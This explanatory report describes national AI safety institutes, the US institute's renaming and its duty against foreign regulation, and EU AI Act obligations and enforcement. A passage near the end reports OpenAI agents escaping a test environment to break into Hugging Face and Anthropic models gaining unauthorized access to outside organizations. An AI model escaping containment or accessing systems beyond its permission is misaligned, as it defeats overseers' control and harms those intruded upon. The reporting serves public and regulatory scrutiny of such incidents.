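# National AI safety institutes and US efforts to counter foreign AI regulation

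## What an AI safety institute is and which governments have one

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies the risks they may pose. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or something similar. The institutes belong to ministries, standards agencies or public research bodies, and they mostly depend on AI companies for access to new models. Except for the European Union's AI Office, they have no power to make rules or punish anyone for breaking them.

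The institutes' names no longer describe them very well. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name that June. "AI safety institute" remains the usual term for all of them because their daily work has changed less than their names. In June 2025, the American office also gained the unusual duty of guarding American technology against foreign regulation. It also tests models with other governments' institutes, and some of those governments write the regulations in question.

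### What the institutes test, and how

The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, and governments have not agreed on where the frontier begins. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a US working group that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) is to develop a confidential benchmark under a presidential order of June 2026. The NSA will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models. Developers who join the voluntary scheme can ask in advance whether a model still in progress is likely to qualify.

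An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, usually a dangerous one, compared with what they could manage without it. For example, to study whether a chatbot could teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus, evaluators can recruit 100 people with no laboratory training and set them a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Half get ordinary internet search, and the other half get search plus the model. If 12 of the 50 people in the search group succeed and 20 of the 50 in the model group do, the measured uplift is 16 percentage points.

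Those numbers are invented, but they show why such tests are hard to run well. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size, in either direction, about one time in twelve. The US institute published draft guidance on the subject on 24 November 2026. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI. An earlier document in NIST's news list makes the related point that evaluators get more valid results if they spell out the statistical model they use to analyze their scores.

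Many evaluations need no volunteers. The evaluators give the AI model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the results. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), an institute can download the model without anyone's permission. The US institute has assessed two Chinese models with published weights in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

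Testing a closed model before its release requires an agreement with the company. The US institute signed its first two in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, since testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous request.

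### Testing, standards and regulation

Governments do three separate jobs in AI: testing models, writing technical standards and regulating. An AI safety institute has a considerably narrower role than the American car safety agency, which does most of the equivalent work for its industry. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how that agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards.

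An institute can test a model, report that it is good at finding software flaws, and suggest fixes to the developer. But the developer may ignore the suggestions, and the government may have no legal means of stopping the release.

A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement, such as a common procedure for measuring how often a model leaks private data. Standards are voluntary, but a law may accept them as proof of compliance. In the United States, private bodies lead the process and NIST contributes material. One of its methods is the "zero draft", which NIST describes as a preliminary standard, as thorough as possible, that stakeholders help write before it enters the private-sector process. The US institute takes part in this work, and in February 2026 it launched a program on standards for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own for hours. NIST's *Announcing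 the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "industry-led development of agent standards" and US leadership in international standards bodies among the program's aims.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the institutes that regulates, meaning that it makes or enforces binding rules. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies offering general-purpose AI models in Europe. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require changes and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office tests models under a statute, whereas the American and British institutes test them by consent. The American institute can only help industry write standards, and its own page on NIST's website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence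 (CAISSI)*, calls both those standards and its agreements with developers "voluntary".

Australia splits these jobs between two bodies. Its AI Safety Institute sits in the industry department, and a separate Office of AI opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the new office is tasked with designing and legislating a new Australian AI "standard", with mandatory requirements for large data centers. Mandatory requirements in legislation are regulation, even if they are called a "standard", and the institute is not drafting them.

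The US government has asked an office that makes no binding rules to resist binding rules in other countries. The office has no legal authority over foreign regulators, so any influence it has on them must come from other sources, such as its test results, its part in technical standards, or its standing with companies and other governments.

### How the institutes arose

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had argued that AI companies could not be left to "mark their own homework", and he used the summit to turn an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week. It grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the administration placed it inside NIST, an agency with more than a century of experience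 in measurement but almost none in regulating companies.

Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network, which began work that November. Several of these countries did not yet have an institute when they signed the agreement. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024 and France in January 2025, while Australia did not announce one until November 2025.

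| Government | Body | Year | Parent body | Power to enforce rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | No |
| European Union | EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Yes |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No |
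| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | No |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 2025 | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No |
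| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | None; a coalition of institutions | No |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No |

A "no" in the last column applies only to the institute, not to its government. China, for example, regulates AI quite heavily through other agencies. Its association fits the category least well of those in the table, because it is a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks rather than a government office. India's institute also spreads its projects across universities and other partners, but it is backed by a ministry. Singapore gave the role to a research center that had existed since 2022.

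Other sources are most likely to get the British entry wrong, because the institute changed departments in 2026. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from the same week, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government. Some accounts instead name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet as the parent, because the reorganization created that office and gave it the core Cabinet Office functions. The old department still appears in the footer of the institute's web page for its directors' letter of 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

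The US institute is still formally part of NIST, but its position has become less clear because officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the request in November 2026.

### Why the British and American institutes changed their names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the country's AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. It kept the abbreviation AISI. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean that it would not work on issues such as biased algorithms and freedom of speech.

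The American institute was called the US AI Safety Institute from November 2023 until 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's stated reason, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but in the same statement he said the center's tests would still serve national security.

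The third name came from Executive Order 14434, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason, according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The newspaper attributes the change to the president's wish to improve AI's poor public image.

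NIST does not seem to have announced the institute's new name separately, but the change most likely took effect in the first days of October 2026. NIST edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. CNA called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in a 12 October news report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

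Despite its new name, the office does not test only "superintelligence", which researchers generally use to mean a system that would far surpass people at nearly everything. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out that the order takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, so it would include an email spam filter.

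The duties on the CAISSI page are almost word for word those that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the 2026 renaming changed almost nothing. The 2025 renaming is harder to judge. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded at the time that the primary role looked "more or less the same", which was fair for model testing, security guidance and voluntary agreements with companies. But representing the United States against foreign regulation was not among the tasks that FedScoop listed as carrying over, and it does not appear in NIST's 2024 description of the institute, which mentions tests and guidelines to speed up safe innovation "here in the United States and around the world".

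## What "a single US point of contact" can mean

In a single statement, the Commerce Department made the US institute "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government and gave it its duty toward foreign regulation. These are different jobs, but readers can easily confuse them. Industry groups have since argued to Congress that a strong American contact would help the country resist stricter rules abroad. Their argument works only if dealing with companies helps in dealing with foreign governments, which it may. People also use "point of contact" for a third job, testing models on behalf of the rest of the government.

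### Three different jobs

A front door is the one federal office that AI companies deal with. A developer that wants a test, or advice about foreign hackers, goes there, and the staff find the right people elsewhere in the government. A lead evaluator is the office whose model tests the rest of the US government relies on, so that each agency does not have to test every new model itself. A foreign representative speaks for the United States to other governments about AI rules. It needs authority to state the American position and, if it is going to bargain, something to offer or withhold.

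Suppose an American company is about to release a model that is unusually good at chemistry. The company sends a request to an office in Washington, which passes it to a government laboratory. The laboratory finds that the model gives novices little help in making nerve agents, and the White House accepts the result. Meanwhile, a foreign parliament is debating a bill that would make the company wait 90 days before selling such a model, and an American trade official goes there to argue against it. The Washington office is the front door, the laboratory is the lead evaluator, and the trade official's agency is the foreign representative. Each can do its job without the powers of the other two, though the trade official would probably want the laboratory's results.

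The Commerce Department already has a second point of contact for AI companies, the National AI Center, which it opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to support exports of American AI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* reports that the center now also helps AI companies work directly with federal agencies. Moksh Jawa, the department's chief technology officer, looks to the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to evaluate the products. So a company might reasonably go to the San Francisco center to sell a model to the government and to the US institute to have the same model tested for dangerous abilities.

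### The statement of June 2025, duty by duty

The title the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the institute on 3 June 2025 is narrower than it sounds. The institute is "industry's" contact, whose purpose is to "facilitate testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems. It is also the "primary" contact, so there can be others. The department then listed six duties, which are grouped below.

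| Duty in the June 2025 statement | Sense of "point of contact" |
|---|---|
| Write security guidelines with the rest of NIST and help industry develop voluntary standards | Front door, loosely |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Front door for the agreements, lead evaluator for the tests |
| Lead assessments of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Lead evaluator |
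| Lead assessments of security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors | Lead evaluator |
| Coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security, White House science and intelligence officials on test methods and tests | Lead evaluator |
| Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; work with a NIST laboratory toward US dominance of international AI standards | Foreign representative |

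Most of the listed duties are evaluation work, despite the list's title. The first duty fits that title least well because people can use guidelines without contacting the institute, though helping industry with standards is a service to companies. Two of the evaluation duties cover foreign AI systems, but the institute can test a Chinese model without contacting the Chinese government.

Only the last of the six duties involves speaking to other governments about their rules. The department introduced all six with the words "To that end", as if each served the institute's role in testing and research. That makes sense for the first five, but it is harder to see how opposing a foreign law would help with testing. The department may have expected companies to bring their complaints about foreign rules to the office that already tests their models, but it did not say so.

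The verbs also suggest that the institute has a lower rank in representation abroad than in evaluation. It is to "lead" several kinds of evaluation but only to "represent" American interests abroad, which other offices also do. The agencies it must coordinate with are partners for testing, and they do not include the State Department or the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the two that a representative abroad would most need.

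The commerce secretary could add this duty by announcement because no statute defined the institute's work. In late 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to authorize the institute, warned that "simple department-level action" could change its scope or abolish it. Lutnick's statement was an action of that kind. But a commerce secretary can assign work only to his own staff, and he cannot give them the powers of the State Department or USTR.

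In late November 2026, NIST's page for the institute still listed representation abroad last. Apart from the new term "SI", the main change from the 2025 text is that "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the institute's partner on standards. This may only be a change of wording, and it gives the institute no new power abroad.

In May 2026, NIST slightly widened the institute's other role, as industry's primary contact. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it added "best practice development" to the subjects this role covers. The announcement contains nothing about foreign regulation.

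### Where each job came from

Under President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 October 2024, had already made the institute the "primary" government contact for private developers on voluntary testing before and after release. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would also be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending fixes.

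In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Serena Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, read the phrase "industry's primary point of contact" as a break from the AI safety institute's earlier mission, which included working with academics and civil society as well. The phrase is weak evidence of a break, since Biden's memorandum contained nearly the same one. The tasks each administration gave the institute are better evidence. Biden had told it that its tests should also address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

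The same memorandum also told the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of AI systems before release on behalf of the whole government, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of systems to act on their own. There were large exceptions to this role. The Department of Energy kept nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency was to build up classified testing of models' ability to assist cyberattacks. Other agencies could still test systems they were considering buying. The institute had no responsibility for evaluating systems that the government might use for national security. It would still see most results, because agencies that tested AI systems had to share their findings with it within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

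Some of that arrangement survived the change of administration. NIST (2026) called the institute a "central hub" for model testing within the government in slides for a NIST advisory committee dated 27 March 2026. The institute chairs a task force on national security testing whose other members come from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The May 2026 agreements also allow classified testing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the institute, and its influence has shrunk in other ways this year.

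Biden did not appoint the institute to represent the United States abroad. In his memorandum, he directed the State Department to write the strategy for international AI governance, in coordination with the Commerce Department and four other bodies. That part of the text does not mention the institute. The strategy was supposed to promote shared norms and standards with allies, which is different from guarding against their regulations. NIST staff already took part in international discussions. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and expert groups at the OECD. This gave the agency some experience of working with foreign officials, but no authority to decide what the United States would accept.

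The idea of a "single" contact has a different source, a 15-page submission that OpenAI sent in March 2025 to the White House, which was collecting suggestions for an AI plan. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed "a single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government", overseen by the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The proposal appears under the heading "Preemption", which means the overriding of state laws by federal law. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in US states that year and wanted relief from them.

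OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share their models and what they had learned about risks with the government. In return, they would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models, easier routes to government contracts, and access to classified intelligence about threats. Lehane said in an interview that Insurance Journal carried that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI concedes in a footnote to the submission that only Congress could override the state laws.

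Elsewhere in the submission, in a chapter on export controls, OpenAI asked the US government to keep using "commercial diplomacy" to represent companies in standards bodies and to encourage regulators abroad to adopt "pro-growth" policies. In the chapter on copyright, it asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms. OpenAI assigned neither task to the single point of contact or to any other named office. It came closest to linking the point of contact with foreign regulation when it complained that some state bills copied the European Union's AI law. Blocking those bills would keep European-style rules out of the United States but would not change the rules in Europe.

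Less than three months later, Lutnick's statement included several of the functions that OpenAI had proposed for the front door, including comparing American and rival systems and checking foreign models for backdoors. The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that the Commerce Department borrowed from OpenAI. The department left out the relief from state laws, which it had no power to grant. It also gave the institute a duty related to foreign regulation that neither OpenAI nor Biden had included.

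The administration did not build on that duty when it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), puts the institute in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and gives it many smaller jobs. It says too many international bodies have advocated "burdensome regulations", but it assigns the work of opposing them to the State and Commerce departments without naming the institute. Commerce could delegate its share to the institute. The official who set out the American position on global AI governance in June 2026 was Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies that try to govern, but left room to work with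 allies on some security threats.

The institute still has an international aim. The March 2026 slides list five focus areas, one of which is to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The other four are spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. "Adoption" gives the international work a commercial purpose, and foreign regulation is only one possible obstacle to it. A hospital abroad might avoid an American model because of the law, the model's price or its poor performance in the local language. The slides describe the institute's tests, partnerships and guidelines at some length but contain no example of it trying to change a foreign rule.

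### What "burdensome and unnecessary" leaves undefined

The Commerce Department did not define either adjective. It joined them with "and", so on a strict reading the duty covers only rules that are both burdensome and unnecessary, which would exclude a burdensome rule that addresses a real danger. But the department did not specify who decides whether a rule is necessary, or for what purpose, and a government that has just passed a law presumably thinks it is.

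Trade law has a more precise test for a similar word. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a country's technical regulations must not create "unnecessary obstacles" to trade. A regulation fails if it restricts trade more than is needed to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. Two governments can therefore argue about what a rule is for and whether a less restrictive one would work as well. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, stresses in a training module that the agreement is also meant to leave countries enough discretion to protect health, national security and consumers. The test has limits here because the agreement covers trade in goods, and many customers use AI models as online services.

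A hypothetical law shows the difference. It requires developers to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, at $2 million per model, and to send the results to the regulator before release. The US institute runs similar tests, so American officials could hardly claim that the risk is imaginary. They might still call the law unnecessary because it duplicates American testing. The foreign regulator could answer that the American tests are voluntary and that it never sees the results. The WTO test would require both sides to discuss whether a cheaper measure, such as access to the American results, would protect the public equally well, while Lutnick's wording does not require that discussion.

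"Regulation of American technologies" is just as ambiguous. It could mean only rules that single out American companies, or any rule that applies to them. The WTO agreement has a separate provision on discrimination, which requires a country to treat imported products no less favorably than similar domestic ones. Lutnick's phrase has no such condition, so it could cover a law that treats French and American developers alike.

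The vagueness probably suits American officials, who can choose which laws to contest, but foreign officials cannot tell in advance whether the institute will accept or oppose a given rule. Oduro concluded in June 2025 that the new duty put the network of institutes "into question". The network has survived so far, although its members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

### How an office without legal power can oppose a foreign law

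The institute can "guard against" a foreign law only by persuading the people who write it or by helping American officials who have more leverage. It cannot sign a treaty, impose a tariff, bring a trade dispute or exempt an American company from the law where that company does business.

NIST has run a modest version of this for other products for years. Under the WTO agreement, governments must announce certain technical rules before they take effect, so that others can comment. NIST is the official American contact point for this system. According to NIST's *U.S. Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Enquiry Point and Notification Authority*, its staff track the announcements, request missing texts, and send American companies' comments to the foreign authority, with copies to US trade agencies. They do not negotiate. An office at USTR handles the negotiations and coordinates American policy,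 according to that agency's *Technical Barriers to Trade*. So the United States already has a single contact point for foreign technical rules, inside the same agency as the institute, and it mostly relays documents for the officials who negotiate.

The institute could do more than forward messages because it has its own evidence. In the chemistry example, it could show the foreign parliament that the model gives novices little help, and the trade official could use that result to argue for a shorter delay. If the tests had shown that the model helps novices a lot, the result would have given the bill's supporters their best argument. The institute's evidence therefore helps weaken a foreign rule only if the tests find little risk and foreign officials trust that the institute would have reported a high risk too.

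Technical standards offer a slower route. If a foreign law accepts as proof of compliance a standard that American experts helped write, companies may be able to comply using tests they already run, which would lower their costs without changing the law. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, draws on earlier work that describes three ways for institutes to contribute to standards: through broad international bodies, in smaller groups of countries, or in pairs. Small groups respond faster and bring more expertise, while broad ones have more legitimacy.

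NIST's March 2026 slides show both ends of that range. They pair the Action Plan's call for international advocacy with the "zero drafts" project, whose texts NIST intends to pass on to standards organizations. The only foreign government body NIST named among the institute's own partners was the British institute, which can share test methods but has no power over British law.

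## Which foreign rules bind American AI companies

An American AI company comes under another country's law when it offers its product to customers there, even if it has no office or staff in that country. A toy maker in Ohio has to meet European safety rules for the toys it sells in France, and the European Union treats AI models in much the same way.

The EU's AI Act requires by far the most of American frontier developers of any foreign law in force in December 2026. South Korea's law is less demanding, Japan's has no penalties, and Britain has no statute for frontier models. China's rules are strict, but the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots there.

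### Why a company may follow European rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules shape business outside Europe. Sometimes other governments copy a European law, as many did with the EU's data protection regulation. More often, a company that has to change its product for Europe finds it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere. Bradford argues that this happens only when the market is too large to give up, the regulator can enforce strict rules, customers can't move away from those rules, and making separate versions of the product is expensive.

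AI models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great cost, and is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If European law requires the company to test that model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft, American customers get the same tested and protected model. The service around the model is much easier to divide by market, since a chatbot can show a warning label in Spain but not in Texas.

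A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. So the Brussels effect is probably strong for testing and security but weak for labels and individual features.

### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. A separate set of duties for general-purpose models affects frontier developers more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these duties defines a "provider" as whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies outside the EU. A company places a model on the market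 when it first makes the model available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

The rules set two thresholds for the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Commission generally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose if it produces text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, carries "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale.

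A company training a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would pass the higher threshold of 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Frontier training runs usually last weeks or months, so a frontier developer can hardly stay below the threshold. A company above it may still argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can also designate smaller models if they are among the most capable.

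Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information about its model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release their models for free under open-source licenses are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk.

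Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The US institute tests for several of these risks, but manipulation and fundamental rights go well beyond the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick told it to concentrate on.

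The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. All five companies that have testing agreements with the US institute have accepted the safety and security chapter, so the American and European offices deal with largely the same firms.

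The European Commission promised companies that sign the Code less paperwork and said it would concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. It must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, an annotated text of the AI Act's provision on fines for model providers, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives it misleading information, ignores a measure it has requested, or refuses it access to a model. The maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover reported in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* applies to other parts of the Act, such as the banned uses.

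These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), issued shortly before enforcement started, sets out how models will be inspected. The Commission may demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company's own employees have. It may make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

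### A release in Europe, step by step

A hypothetical Californian company with a turnover of $20 billion has signed the Code. On 4 January 2027, it approves a training run far above 10^25 operations. Because it now knows that the model will pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 18 January, quite possibly before training has begun.

In the spring, the company's testers try to get the model to help with nerve agents and with breaking into a practice network. The model turns out to be good at hacking, so the company adds safeguards and tests it again. The company writes up the risks and safeguards for the AI Office, as the Code requires, and completes the technical documentation. It also publishes a summary of the training content and hires a firm in Dublin as its EU representative.

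The company releases the model in Europe and the United States on 1 June. It does not need approval, because the Act has no licensing system for general-purpose models. A Dutch firm that uses the model in its accounting software gets its own set of documents, which explain what the model can do and where it fails.

In August, criminals use the model to break into a Belgian bank. Under the Code, the company has five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to send the AI Office a first report. The AI Office asks for the test records, finds the answer incomplete and demands access to the model. Its evaluators get around the safeguards in an afternoon. The Commission asks for stronger safeguards, and the company refuses.

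The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The fine could reach $600 million. The company may appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The US institute has no formal role in this sequence. It might have tested the same model in May, and the company could add the results to its file, but the Commission would decide how much weight to give them.

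### What the AI Office has done with its powers

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative.

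Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models in use. More than 30 other companies had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, which asked them about this and about copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, which suggests that the requests were not aimed only at American firms.

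The more serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public and voluntarily handed over documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

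In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not announced any fine under these rules or ordered any model off the market.

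The two cases may also settle how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

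The obvious objection to that reading is that a company places a model on the market by making it available to customers, and a model that breaks out of a test is hardly being offered to anyone. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if the company was already selling the same model in Europe, because a provider must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

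The AI Office has a fairly small staff for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to the news service Agence Europe. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it then gained 38 more to oversee compliance. It can call on outside evaluators and a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting in October about models escaping control. In November, several European advocacy groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the computing power figures.

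### Rules in South Korea, Japan, Britain and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, must assess and reduce the risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act gives the Korean institute a legal basis and a supporting role in safety work, but the science ministry enforces it.

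Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 meant mainly to promote the technology. The law directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines. Japan's AI safety institute publishes guidance on testing and has no powers over companies.

Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the country still has no such statute. American developers must follow British data protection and online safety laws when they serve British users, and separate regulators enforce those laws. A company that shows the British institute an unreleased model currently runs little legal risk.

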